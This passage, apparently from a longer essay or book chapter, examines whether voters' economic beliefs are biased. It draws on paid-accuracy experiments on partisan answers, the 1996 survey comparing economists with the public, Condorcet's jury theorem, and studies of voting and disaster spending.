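People could look up the answers to most of these questions, and a payment might tempt them to do so. In April and May 2025, Graham therefore asked more than 2,800 Americans to forecast economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published, and offered some of them $2 for the right number. Eric Dolan describes the experiment in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (2025). Before the 2024 election, Democrats had a much better opinion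 of the economy than Republicans did, but by April 2025, with Trump back in office, the reverse was true.

Among people offered no prize, Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread.) Among people who could win $2, the gap was 0.38, and the difference between the two gaps was small enough to be chance. The prize led people to spend longer on the questions and made them more likely to look things up, but their answers were no less partisan. When Graham asked people to write down their thoughts before answering, those who could win the prize did not reason more even-handedly.

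Graham concludes that the partisan gap was mostly genuine. The result also counts against Caplan's version of biased inference. Caplan predicts that when error is expensive, people will think harder and become less biased as a result. People did think harder, but their bias did not shrink. This evidence is limited, though, because the prize was only $2. Few people could expect to give the exact figure, so the chance of winning was worth far less than that to most of them.

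A larger reward in a similar experiment produced a very different result. For *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (2026), the economists Ryan Rholes and Alena Wabitsch asked about 1,000 Americans in September 2024, and about 1,000 in March 2025, to predict inflation over the next year. Some would receive a fixed $4 a year later and others up to $10, depending on how close their forecasts came. These are the forecasts from March 2025, when Trump was president:

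| | Democrats, mean | Republicans, mean | Democrats, median | Republicans, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not paid for accuracy | 14.9% | −1.6% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Paid for accuracy | 6.3% | −0.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Rholes and Wabitsch lined up each party's forecasts from lowest to highest, matched them, and measured roughly the average difference. Payment reduced this gap by about 75 per cent before the election and 66 per cent afterwards. People whose party was out of power responded most, meaning Republicans before the election and Democrats afterwards. Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement is cheap talk.

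The medians show a smaller change. In March 2025 the median Democratic forecast was 3.2 points above the median Republican one without accuracy pay and 2 points above it with accuracy pay, a fall of a little over a third. Payment therefore mainly changed extreme forecasts. A Democrat who predicts that prices will rise by 40 per cent is probably protesting or guessing wildly, and a reward for accuracy discourages both. This may explain part of the difference from Graham's results. He found that answers about inflation were less stable than answers about economic growth, so the inflation answers may include more careless guesses that payment can remove.

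Rholes and Wabitsch attribute what remains to motivated beliefs, and find it concentrated among people who were pessimistic about the economy. They may be right, but honest differences in what people have read or experienced would produce much the same pattern.

### The COVID questions

The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest these experiments come to a hard risk. In spring 2020, Robbett and Matthews repeated their comparison of individuals and voters in a study of more than 600 Americans. One question was how many COVID tests the United States had completed per million residents, given that Italy had completed about 3,000. The right answer was between 100 and 2,000. Individuals earned a reward if they were right, and voters earned it if at least five of a random group of nine were right.

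Among voters, 34.2 per cent of Republicans and 14.2 per cent of Democrats chose answers saying that the United States had tested at least as many people as Italy, which would have suited the Trump administration. Among individuals, whose own answers decided whether they were paid, the figures were 33.7 and 12.6 per cent. The gap was thus about the same in both groups, whereas in 2016 it had been much smaller among individuals. Answers about the death rate from the disease followed a similar pattern. Robbett and Matthews had expected Americans to agree on the facts, and concluded that the two sides held genuinely different beliefs.

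They suggest that the threat may have overwhelmed people's usual impulse to cheer for their party, or that conflicting information early in the pandemic may have led each party's supporters to believe different stories. A second team reached a similar result that July. Peterson and Iyengar (2022), in *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, found that paying people for right answers changed their beliefs about the virus very little and did not change which news sources they preferred for health information. They had earlier found that payment reduced the partisan divide by about a third on topics such as climate change, gun sales and voter fraud. COVID is among the subjects in Graham's collection with the weakest evidence of expressive responding.

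Paying people for correct answers can reduce the bias that enters while they are answering, but much of the bias that Thaler and others have studied enters earlier, when people see the news and decide whether to trust it. A Republican who chose to get her news from a partisan channel in March could hold a sincere but biased belief by July, and offering her a prize then would not undo months of selective watching. Bias that remains when people are paid is therefore not proof that they simply made honest errors.

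Caplan might have expected the pandemic to make people more objective, because a mistake about a deadly disease can kill the person who makes it. But except for the one about the death rate, the questions did not cover anything people needed to know to stay safe. A woman who wrongly believes that her country tests more people than Italy can still wash her hands and avoid crowds. A mistaken belief about the death rate is more dangerous, because she may use it to decide whether to go to a wedding. It is therefore harder for Caplan to explain why the gap persisted on that question.

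### What a $2 prize can show about larger stakes

The prizes in these experiments ranged from 10 cents to $10. The $5 that a mildly altruistic voter might expect to lose by voting the wrong way happens to fall in that range. If she noticed that loss, the experiments suggest that it could remove a modest part of her bias. But respondents read on the screen that they will earn money for being right, whereas voters don't see the expected cost of an error on the ballot paper.

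It is less clear whether much larger stakes reduce bias further. Two experiments in Graham's collection varied the size of the prize, and neither gives convincing evidence that they do. One reason may be that a few cents are enough for people to realize that the researchers want a factual answer. Beyond that, extra money would help only those who could find a better answer by thinking harder, and there may not be many of them.

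Very large prizes tempt people to look up the answers. If everyone did, Democrats and Republicans would give the same answers, and the researchers would learn nothing about what either group had believed.

Caplan also expects high stakes to improve people's thinking over the long run, whereas a prize announced just before a question they have 20 seconds to answer can only change how they use what they already know. The gap that remains in these experiments might shrink if people had a year to prepare and their savings depended on the answer, or stay the same if they trusted the wrong sources throughout that year.

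Household spending offers some evidence about larger stakes. When the US presidency changes parties, supporters of the winner become much more optimistic about the economy and supporters of the loser much more pessimistic. If they believed their forecasts, we would expect the optimists to buy more cars and the pessimists to save. *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (2015) found no effect of these shifts on household spending in administrative data.

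That looks like Caplan's protectionist who buys a foreign car, since people hold a partisan view of the economy when it doesn't affect their own money and ignore it when it would. Expressive responding would produce the same pattern, as would an honest belief that the national economy has little to do with one's own job. Rholes and Wabitsch also cite several studies finding that partisan sentiment affects spending, so the evidence is mixed.

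People's descriptions of their own finances also suggest that bias shrinks when mistakes cost money. Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) found in daily Gallup polls that answers to questions about society were the most politicised, while people's assessments of their personal finances were less sensitive to party. Caplan would say this is because mistakes about one's own finances are expensive. But people also know their own finances better than the national economy, which makes unbiased answers easier.

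The experiments also cover only some of the beliefs that matter in politics. Researchers can pay people for right answers when everyone accepts the same source, as with official unemployment figures. They generally avoid paying for answers about political rumours, because people may reject the researchers' idea of the truth and guess what the researchers want to hear. Caplan's main examples are claims about causes, such as whether tariffs make a country richer, which have no official answer. A voter could be paid for correctly stating the size of the trade deficit and still believe that the deficit is making her country poorer.

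## Why voters' errors may not cancel out

Partisan bias may do less harm in an election than it seems to do in a survey. If two parties have about the same number of supporters, and the two sides make equally large errors in opposite directions, the errors cancel out. The electorate can then be right on average even if most voters are biased.

Caplan's theory can explain bad policy only if voters' errors are systematic, so that they do not cancel.

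### How an ignorant electorate could choose well

According to Caplan, the typical economist thinks that voters don't know what they are doing but that it doesn't matter. Some people underestimate the benefits of immigration and others overestimate them, so the average voter may be right even if few individuals are.

Caplan illustrates the argument with an extreme case in which 99 per cent of voters know nothing and choose at random between two candidates, while 1 per cent are well informed. The random votes split almost evenly, giving each candidate about 49.5 per cent of the total, so the candidate preferred by most of the informed voters wins. In an electorate of 100 million, each candidate's random votes would typically differ from an even split by only about 5,000, while there would be a million informed votes.

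Combined guesses can be very accurate. When 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was within a pound of the truth. On the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, the studio audience's most popular answer was right 91 per cent of the time. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argue that opinion polls benefit in the same way, since random mistakes in individual answers tend to cancel out when the answers are combined.

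The argument that voters' errors cancel out fails if uninformed voters lean far enough toward the wrong side. Suppose a tenth of voters are informed and all of them vote correctly. Of every 100 voters, 90 are then uninformed, and the wrong side wins if more than 50 of them, about 56 per cent, vote for it. If only 1 per cent of voters are informed, the wrong side needs about 50.5 per cent of the uninformed vote. If a quarter are informed, it needs about 67 per cent.

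Informed voters are rarely unanimous, and they have less influence when they disagree. If a tenth of voters are informed and they split 60 to 40 in favour of the better policy, the worse policy gets 4 of their votes in every 100 cast. To win, it needs just over 46 of the other 90, or about 51 per cent. A slight shared tendency among uninformed voters to prefer the worse policy can therefore outvote a well-informed minority.

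### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet made a more ambitious argument for trusting majorities. His theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, that all have the same chance of being right, and that their votes are independent, meaning that learning that one member is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and a very large group is almost certain to be right.

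For example, if each voter independently has a 51 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters will be right about 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 per cent. But if each voter has only a 49 per cent chance, a majority of 10,001 will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Under the theorem, whether a large electorate is likely to be right therefore depends on whether the typical voter does better than a coin toss.

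The assumption that votes are independent is also hard to satisfy. Secret ballots prevent voters from copying each other, but *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that votes will still be correlated if something else influences many voters at once. For example, jurors hear the same witnesses, and citizens share a language, many ideas and often the same news.

Suppose everyone in a country reads one newspaper, which is accurate on four issues out of five and misleading on the fifth. Each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right when the newspaper is accurate and a 40 per cent chance when it is misleading. A single voter will then be right 56 per cent of the time. An electorate of millions will almost always be right when the newspaper is accurate and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it will be right 80 per cent of the time, and adding more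 voters can't improve on that.

Theorists have tried to save the theorem by considering the votes separately for each set of shared circumstances. Among people who have all read the same misleading article, for example, knowing that one voter is mistaken gives us no further reason to think another is. That makes independence plausible, but it undermines the other assumption, because these voters are more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) used weaker assumptions to prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The electorate in the newspaper example is like this. It is right more often than a single reader but is far from infallible.

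These theorems cannot tell us whether voters do better than a coin toss on a given question. That requires evidence about what voters believe.

### Economists and the public in 1996

There is no official answer to whether tariffs make a country richer, so Caplan judges voters' beliefs against those of economists. Psychologists who study biases similarly compare people's answers with accepted rules of logic or statistics.

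Economists and the public disagree about tariffs. In a 2000 survey, 72.5 per cent of economists generally agreed that tariffs and import quotas usually reduce a society's welfare, and another 20.1 per cent agreed with reservations. In 2002, when Americans' support for free trade was at its highest in a long-running series of polls, 50 per cent still thought tariffs necessary to protect some jobs, and only 38 per cent sympathised with eliminating them. The two surveys were worded differently, so some of the disagreement may have come from the questions.

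The *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University avoided this problem in the 1996 Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy. They asked 1,510 randomly chosen members of the public and 250 economists the same questions by telephone. *What Makes People Think like Economists* (Caplan 2001) explains that the economists were a random sample of American Economic Association members who had doctorates, worked full-time as economists and specialised in domestic policy.

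Caplan analysed 37 of the questions and found four patterns in the public's answers. He calls them anti-market bias (underestimating how well markets make private greed serve the public), anti-foreign bias (underestimating the benefits of dealing with foreigners), make-work bias (judging prosperity by employment rather than production) and pessimistic bias (thinking the economy is in bad shape and getting worse). This table gives one question for each bias, with the average answers from Caplan's *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure*. Respondents said whether each item was not a reason (0), a minor reason (1) or a major reason (2) why the economy was not doing better.

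| Bias | Possible reason | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-market | Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| Anti-foreign | Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.48 |
| Make-work | Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.27 |
| Pessimistic | The federal deficit is too big | 1.73 | 1.14 |

The survey also asked why petrol prices had risen that year. According to Caplan's *Straight Talk About Economic Literacy*, 89 per cent of economists chose supply and demand, while 74 per cent of the public chose oil companies' efforts to increase their profits. Caplan objects to the public's explanation because oil companies always want higher profits, so greed cannot explain why prices sometimes fall. He similarly argues that if machines destroyed jobs for good, the mechanisation of farming would have left most people unemployed.

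The public and economists both thought poor education was a serious problem, and they gave almost the same answers about how much a president can do to improve the economy. But on most questions the public's answers differed systematically from the economists'. Registered voters held nearly the same beliefs as people who weren't registered.

### Testing whether economists are the biased ones

Economists differ from other Americans in more than their knowledge of economics. They earn more and have safer jobs, and may think that imports and downsizing do little harm because they themselves are unlikely to suffer. Many critics also think that economists favour free markets for ideological reasons.

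Caplan reasoned that if economists held their views because they were rich or conservative, rich or conservative people who were not economists should share them. He tested this with a regression, which estimates how much an answer changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same. The characteristics were education, income, job security, recent and expected income growth, race, sex, age, party, ideology and whether the person was an economist.

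From this he estimated the beliefs of what he calls the "Enlightened Public", meaning the answers average Americans would give if they had doctorates in economics but kept the same income, politics and other characteristics. These answers would match the actual public's if self-interest and ideology explained all of the public's disagreement with economists, and would match the economists' if self-interest and ideology explained none of it.

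One survey question asked whether high taxes were holding the economy back. The public's average answer was 1.50 and the economists' was 0.77, a gap of 0.73. Each extra level of education, on a seven-level scale, lowered the answer by 0.09, and being an economist lowered it by a further 0.32. The average member of the public was 2.46 levels below the top, so raising her education to the top level would lower her answer by 0.22, and training her as an economist as well would bring it down to 0.96. Education and economic training therefore account for 0.54 of the gap, and differences in income, job security, politics and other characteristics account for the other 0.19. Across the whole survey, Caplan attributes no more than 20 per cent of the gap to self-interest and ideology combined.

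Income had little effect. With the other characteristics held constant, 44 per cent of the poorest respondents and 42 per cent of the richest thought that tax breaks for business were a major problem. In Caplan's 2001 analysis, income made a statistically significant difference to only four of the 37 answers, and in three of those four, richer people thought less like economists.

Job security mattered much more. People who felt safe in their jobs thought more like economists, as did people whose incomes had been growing. That gives some support to critics who say economists with permanent university posts find it easy to be optimistic. After Caplan allowed for job security, income growth and the other characteristics, economists and the public no longer differed to a statistically significant degree on one question, about the current state of the economy. On most questions, though, these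 differences in circumstances were too small to explain the gap.

Ideology explained even less. Conservatives' answers were closer to economists' than liberals' were on nine questions and further away on seven. Economists worried less than very conservative Republicans about profits and executive pay, and less than very liberal Democrats about immigration and welfare. *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (Caplan, 2002) found that allowing for party and ideology slightly widened the gap between economists and the public.

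These tests make it unlikely that economists are simply defending their incomes or their party, but they do not rule out a bias that economists of all parties share. Students who already like markets may be more likely to become economists, and their teachers may reinforce the preference. The regression cannot separate these effects from knowledge, because it attributes to economic training any difference between economists and other people that the survey did not measure. Economists may also neglect a harm, such as the loss of a town's main employer, because their methods make it hard to measure. A scale from liberal to conservative would not detect this neglect.

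Caplan replies that people normally trust experts on mathematics or car repair, so critics should have to show what is wrong with economists. He also points out that education moves people towards economists' views even when they have not studied economics. It moved them closer on 19 questions and further away on two. Among the least educated respondents, 69 per cent thought excessive immigration was a major economic problem, compared with 26 per cent of the most educated. This counts against the idea that economists acquire all their distinctive beliefs in graduate school, but educated people may share assumptions they learned from one another. Caplan thinks the public is sometimes closer to the truth than economists are.

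The weak effect of income may also make voters' errors less likely to cancel. If most voters judged policies by their own finances, the same misunderstanding would lead them to support different policies. A voter who blamed high prices on greed might still oppose price controls if she was the one charging those prices. But voters who judge policies by what they think is good for the country have no such reason to disagree, so the same misunderstanding would lead them all to the same mistake. Caplan tentatively concludes that public-spirited voters may choose worse policies than selfish voters with the same mistaken beliefs. Caring about others gives voters a reason to avoid error, but if they do not suspect that they are wrong, it may only make them more likely to err in the same way.

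### Later comparisons

In 2013 the economists Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the answers of 41 senior economists with those of a representative sample of American households on 19 questions. According to *Economists versus everyone else* (2013), a press release from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, when economists strongly agreed with one another, the public usually disagreed with them, so disagreement was greatest on the questions where economists were most confident.

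About a decade later, other researchers compared the views of a panel of 41 economists and 100 members of the public on ten new statements, as reported in the Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ*. For four of the statements, the table gives the percentage of each group who agreed, excluding anyone who was uncertain or had no opinion.

| Statement | Economists | Public |
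|---|---|---|
| Banning large firms from charging excessive prices during a market shock would serve the US economy well | 7% | 80% |
| Dominant firms using their market power are a significant cause of high inflation | 12% | 66% |
| Secure supplies of semiconductors should be a key aim of national policy | 100% | 95% |
| Policymakers who cannot commit to a rule in advance will often follow a poor policy | 92% | 92% |

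The first two gaps are what we would expect from anti-market bias. The average difference between the groups was 25 percentage points, down from 35 in 2013, but the questions were different, so we can't conclude that the public has moved closer to economists. The public sample was also small and young, and only 40 of the 100 had an opinion about banning excessive prices. People who rated their own knowledge of economics highly were no closer to the economists' views. That fits poorly with Caplan's finding about education, although people may be bad at judging how much economics they know.

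The public's mistakes may not all come from four general biases. Nordhaus and Rivers's *The People and the Experts* compared more than 2,000 Americans with the Chicago panel and found that most people were at best modestly informed. People whose ideological, political or religious views conflicted with economists' consensus tended to know less, but which views mattered varied greatly from question to question. Errors might therefore lean one way on energy prices and the other way on another issue. Each could still produce a bad policy, since voters' errors about one policy do not cancel their errors about another.

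More recent surveys show how hard it is to decide whether voters or experts are right. *Harris and Trump economic policies divide voters and economists* (Axios, 2024) reports *Wall Street Journal* polling from the 2024 presidential campaign, in which 79 per cent of voters but only 10 per cent of economists supported ending taxes on tips. Economists objected that the policy would increase deficits and encourage tax avoidance, but also that it would unfairly favour one group of workers, which is a moral judgement. The newest comparison, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, concerned the economic effects of AI. *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that most experts expected significant progress but no economic transformation in the near term. Nobody can yet check these forecasts against outcomes, so any difference between experts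 and the public is not yet evidence that the public is wrong.

### What else could produce the gap

Even the 1996 survey mixes questions of fact with questions of value. Someone who thinks it is unfair for executives to earn hundreds of times as much as their workers may call executive pay a major problem without any theory about its effect on growth. A woman whose town has lost its factory may call trade agreements bad for the economy because she cares more about the people who lose from them than about the total gain. She could accept every factual claim economists make and still answer differently from them.

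Economists tend to emphasise the long run, but this does not explain the whole gap between their answers and the public's. The survey included a question about whether new technology, foreign competition and downsizing would be good or bad for the country in 20 years. On a scale from 0 (bad) to 2 (good), the public's average answer was 1.15 and the economists' was 1.91.

Caplan also considers the objection that answers such as "major reason" are vague, and that ordinary people may use strong words more freely than academics. He replies that people are also wrong about quantities, such as the share of the federal budget spent on foreign aid, which was only 1.2 per cent in 1993. This answers the objection for government spending, but not for questions about causes, where there is no such figure to check the answers against.

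Respondents might also not have meant what they said. Caplan doubts this, because few economic opinions are embarrassing enough to hide. The experiments with paid answers suggest he was too confident, at least about partisans. But the disagreement between the public and economists is not mainly partisan, so insincerity could explain it only if people in both parties exaggerated in the same direction.

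Even if economists are right about technology and trade, and the public sincerely disagrees, the survey does not show that people want to believe what they do. Education narrows the gap, as we would expect if people simply hadn't learned the relevant economics. Caplan sees signs of attachment to their views in his students, who need hours of patient teaching to understand comparative advantage and often go back to their old views after the exam. They may enjoy blaming foreigners, but they may also find the principle hard and forget it, as students forget much of what they learn.

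### Missing a policy's indirect effects

Voters can also make the same honest mistake because they reason about policies in the same incomplete way. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) argue in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* that voters notice a policy's direct effects but underestimate how it will change other people's behaviour, so they favour policies with direct benefits but larger indirect harms, and oppose policies with direct costs but larger indirect benefits.

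They tested this with games in which people earn more if they all cooperate, but each is tempted not to. In a simple example with invented payoffs, two players each decide whether to cooperate, and they can vote for a tax that takes $1 from anyone who cooperates and $4 from anyone who doesn't.

| What happens | Your earnings without the tax | Your earnings with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $10 | $9 |
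| Only the other player cooperates | $12 | $8 |
| Only you cooperate | $4 | $3 |
| Neither cooperates | $6 | $2 |

Without the tax, you earn $2 more by not cooperating, whatever the other player does. So does the other player, so neither cooperates and each gets $6. With the tax, each player earns $1 more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so both cooperate and each gets $9. The tax makes each player $3 better off, even though it lowers the earnings in every row. Someone who assumes people will keep behaving as they do now will compare $6 with $2 and vote against the tax.

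In the experiment, most participants voted against policies that would have helped them cooperate in this way. Participants also supported policies that seemed to offer direct benefits but made cooperation harder and left everyone worse off. They underestimated how much the policies would change other people's choices, and Dal Bó and colleagues found that this mistake affected how participants voted.

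Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, tested whether a better-designed policy could win over such voters. Participants chose between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would make them better off. Only 27.5 per cent supported a reform that worked like a tax. Adding "priority" incentives, which make the reform attractive even to someone who expects other people not to adjust, raised support to 41.7 per cent. A policy that relied only on these incentives got 70 per cent. Most of the increase came from participants who had misjudged how others would behave, so they were willing to support a good policy once its benefits did not depend on that prediction.

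These participants had no obvious reason to enjoy their mistakes, because the games involved money and rules rather than foreigners or a political party, and voting for the wrong rule reduced their own earnings. Their errors tended in the same direction, so the errors would not have cancelled out in a larger group.

Many of the beliefs in Caplan's survey could come from the same mistake of overlooking indirect effects. A tariff directly protects jobs in industries that compete with imports, but its costs reach people indirectly, as firms raise prices and other countries buy fewer exports. When a company replaces workers with machines, people can easily see who lost a job, but not the jobs that later appear elsewhere. Even anti-market bias, which Caplan describes as a failure to see how greed can serve the public, involves overlooking an indirect effect.

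This account also predicts the contrast between shopping and voting, which is central to Caplan's argument. A woman buying a foreign car only has to judge its price and quality, because one purchase will not change how anyone else behaves. To vote well on a tariff, she has to predict how manufacturers, workers and foreign governments will respond. She may be good at the first task and bad at the second even if she tries equally hard at both. Caplan's example of a protectionist who shops sensibly is therefore weaker evidence for rational irrationality than he suggests.

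However, overlooking indirect effects cannot explain every error in the survey. Some people overestimate foreign aid's share of the budget, and others wrongly think that living standards have been falling. Neither mistake involves predicting how people will respond to a policy. The two explanations can also apply to the same voter. She might first support tariffs because she has not thought about their indirect effects, and then resist learning about them because she has come to like her view. Caplan's theory would then explain why her error lasts but not how it began.

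## How voters' errors reach policy, and the test case of disaster spending

A bias shared across an electorate does little harm until someone acts on it. Voters elect the politicians who decide on tariffs, flood defences and laboratory budgets, but those politicians may have reasons to ignore what voters believe.

### Competing for the middle voter

Economists usually start with a simple model in which two parties care only about winning and voters disagree about one issue. Suppose five voters want tariffs of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and each votes for the party whose proposal is closer to her own. If one party proposes 20 per cent and the other 10, the party proposing 10 wins by three votes to two. Any proposal other than 10 per cent can lose to one nearer the middle, so both parties end up offering 10 per cent, the preference of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side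 of her as on the other.

Caplan's 2001 lecture notes add mistaken voters to this model. The voters all want the country to be as rich as possible, and disagree about tariffs only because some of them enjoy false beliefs about trade. If every voter enjoys the same error, both parties must offer the tariff that would be best if the error were true. If voters differ, the median voter's error decides the policy. Suppose the best tariff is zero, but the median voter believes it is 10 per cent. The country gets a 10 per cent tariff however well the most accurate voter understands trade, and the tariff would stay at 10 per cent even if the most deluded voter came to want 100.

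In Caplan's example of a shared error, each voter would pay $100 for the pleasure of believing that her country is invincible, but a war would cost her $100,000. The belief has an expected cost of more than $100 only if her chance of casting the decisive vote is above 1 in 1,000, which it never is in a national election. So everyone votes for war, and each voter has a net loss of $99,900.

Real elections settle many questions at once, so a party with a foolish tariff may win because of its policy on schools. Some people also don't vote. In *From Irrationality to Policy*, a chapter of his 2007 book, Caplan points out that educated people vote more often and agree more with economists. On his measure, the gap between economists and the public is 127 per cent of the average for the least educated Americans and 81 per cent for the most educated. He concludes that the median voter is less mistaken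 than the median non-voter. The difference is probably small, though, since registered and unregistered people gave nearly the same answers in the 1996 survey.

### Politicians who believe, pretend or drag their feet

Caplan expects politicians to think clearly about their own careers, but not necessarily about whether a tariff works. He argues at Econlib (2016) that they need only predict how voters will react to a policy, so they gain little from understanding its real effects better than voters do.

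Politicians who share voters' mistaken beliefs may even have an advantage. A candidate who privately thinks tariffs do harm has to pretend otherwise in every interview, and voters may notice, while a sincere protectionist can say what she thinks. Caplan (2003) argues in *The Logic of Collective Belief* that competition pushes politicians to act on voters' errors and also selects politicians who share them.

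One objection to Caplan's theory is that people with influence are often the most dogmatic. A senator has far more say over a tariff than a voter does, so the theory implies that she should think harder about it. But if voters elected her because she shares their error, thinking harder could lose her the seat. This selection effect could partly answer the objection, but the argument rests on incentives rather than measurement, and it is hard to tell whether a politician sincerely shares voters' beliefs or only pretends to.

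Politicians do not always give voters what they ask for. American trade policy is more open than American voters want, and Caplan thinks this is partly because voters judge politicians by results as well as by policies. In his account, Bill Clinton knew that NAFTA, the free-trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, would raise American living standards, and that most Americans thought the opposite. Clinton chose to defy voters and hope that a stronger economy would win them back, rather than obey them and take the blame for a weaker one.

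Politicians face a similar problem with the public's beliefs about poisons. In a survey that Caplan cites, 36 per cent of the public, but only 4 per cent of toxicologists, agreed that any exposure to pesticides should worry you, however small. More than 60 per cent of the public agreed that it can never be too expensive to reduce the risks from chemicals. A government that took this literally could spend the whole national income on removing traces of harmless substances, and voters would then punish it for ruining the economy. Caplan expects politicians to respond by promising safety but delaying action.

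So voters who care about results leave politicians some room to ignore a popular mistake. But voters may see the results they expect to see. Employment reached a thirty-year high in the 1990s, and opponents of NAFTA still said it had done obvious damage. Politicians also present a new law as a result in itself, whatever it does. And as Caplan acknowledges, the threat of a bad outcome restrains politicians less when a policy's harm lies well in the future. For example, a government that lets its flood defences decay may leave office long before a flood comes.

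### Does political competition correct voters?

Donald Wittman, who wrote a 1995 book defending democracy against theories of political failure, thinks competition gives politicians a reason to inform voters. If a tariff costs each household $500, a rival candidate can win votes by saying so. A voter does not have to study trade herself, because the parties will study it and tell her what they find.

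Caplan argues in his lecture notes that voters prefer candidates who share their confusions to those who lecture them. In Thaler's experiment, people who earned money by seeming truthful sent more falsehoods, which supports his claim. But a politician may be able to win support for a good policy without correcting anyone. When Ghidoni and colleagues redesigned a reform so that its benefits did not depend on how other people responded, many more participants voted for it. Parties that want votes therefore have a reason to look for such designs.

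In *Reply to Caplan*, Wittman also argues that many of the errors people make in surveys do not affect how they vote. Americans on average thought foreign aid took about 10 per cent of the federal budget, when it took about 1 per cent. Wittman expects that most people who overestimate it would still want to cut it if they knew the true figure. He makes the same argument about a 2004 poll in which 52 per cent of George W. Bush's supporters, and 23 per cent of John Kerry's, thought Saddam Hussein had helped to plan the attacks of 11 September 2001. A committed Bush supporter would not have switched to Kerry on learning the truth, so she had little reason to check. This explains why she might not bother to check, but it does not explain why so many Bush supporters made the same mistake.

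Wittman wants economists to test voters the way they test shoppers. Many shoppers believe in useless herbal remedies, yet economists call them rational because they buy less of a product when its price rises. Voters would pass the equivalent test if their support for a policy fell as its cost rose. Wittman grants that Caplan's theory also predicts this. Passing the test would therefore be little evidence that policy is good. A voter who overestimates the benefits of a tariff by $1,000 will like it less as its cost rises, but may keep supporting it long after it has begun to do harm.

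Wittman also proposed an experiment in which some people would choose alone between options that are hard to compare, and others would choose by majority vote. He predicted that majorities would do better than individuals, and larger groups better than smaller ones. Robbett and Matthews later found that participants gave more partisan answers when they voted than when they answered alone. Wittman's prediction was about the majority's decision, which can be better than the typical vote. But Condorcet's theorem implies that larger groups do worse when the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

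### Whom voters hold responsible

Voters might not need to understand policy. They can re-elect governments that deliver prosperity and safe streets and throw out those that don't, which political scientists call retrospective voting. A voter who does this can be wrong about tariffs and still give politicians a reason to choose good tariff policy. But she has to know which politicians are responsible for which results.

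Caplan, Crampton and colleagues, in *Systematically Biased Beliefs about Political Influence*, tested whether Americans do. In February 2008 they had a polling company ask 1,215 adults how much influence different parts of government had over the economy, schools, the federal budget, the Iraq War and crime. They then put the same questions to 673 political scientists who specialised in American politics. The table gives average answers to six of the sixteen questions, on a scale from 1 (very influential) to 4 (not at all influential). The Federal Reserve, the central bank, sets interest rates and has no power over the budget.

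| Influence of | Over | Public | Political scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | How the federal budget is spent | 1.99 | 2.98 |
| Supreme Court | Crime rates | 1.98 | 2.76 |
| President | How well public schools teach | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| State and local governments | How well public schools teach | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Congress | How the federal budget is spent | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| Federal Reserve | The economy | 1.58 | 1.39 |

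Political scientists and the public gave significantly different answers, in the statistical sense, on 15 of the 16 questions. Political scientists are richer, more liberal and more often male than the public, but controlling for these differences and for education reduced the average gap by less than 13 per cent. The public usually overestimated politicians' influence, but it underestimated some important kinds of influence, such as that of state and local governments over schools.

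Caplan and colleagues describe how each kind of mistake can distort politicians' incentives. If voters underestimate a governor's influence over schools, she can safely neglect them. If voters overestimate a president's influence, they will dismiss good presidents for bad luck. A president who expects to lose anyway may gamble on something reckless, because voters can do no worse than remove him. And if voters blame Congress for a war that the president controls, a president whose opponents hold Congress could gain by letting the war drag on.

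More than half of the public said that a candidate's past performance mattered more to them than promises for the future, and another third said that both mattered equally, so these mistakes could affect many votes. Only 14.6 per cent of the people the pollsters tried to reach took part, and the participants' average age was 57, so the sample may not represent all voters well. The survey is also poor evidence that people want to hold these mistaken beliefs. Believing that the Federal Reserve controls the budget seems unlikely to give anyone pleasure, and someone who had heard of both could easily confuse them.

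Disasters are a good case for studying such mistakes because several levels of government share the work. Caplan and colleagues cite research on Houston, where many voters blamed the mayor for flood policies that were the county's responsibility.

### Do voters reward disaster preparedness?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined both how votes affect disaster policy and how that policy affects votes. They collected results for more than 3,000 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and added up federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before each election. Using the official descriptions of spending programmes, they separated relief, which is spent after a disaster on things such as compensation for lost crops, from preparedness, which is spent beforehand on things such as flood control and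 earthquake planning. They also recorded how much damage storms, floods and other disasters had done.

Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections, because places that often flood may also usually vote Republican, which would distort a comparison between counties. Their regression controls for each county's usual support for the president's party, national swings in each year, disaster damage and the party's share of the county's vote in the previous election. It estimates whether the party did better than usual in counties where it had spent more than usual.

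When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Politicians seem to have acted accordingly, since from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

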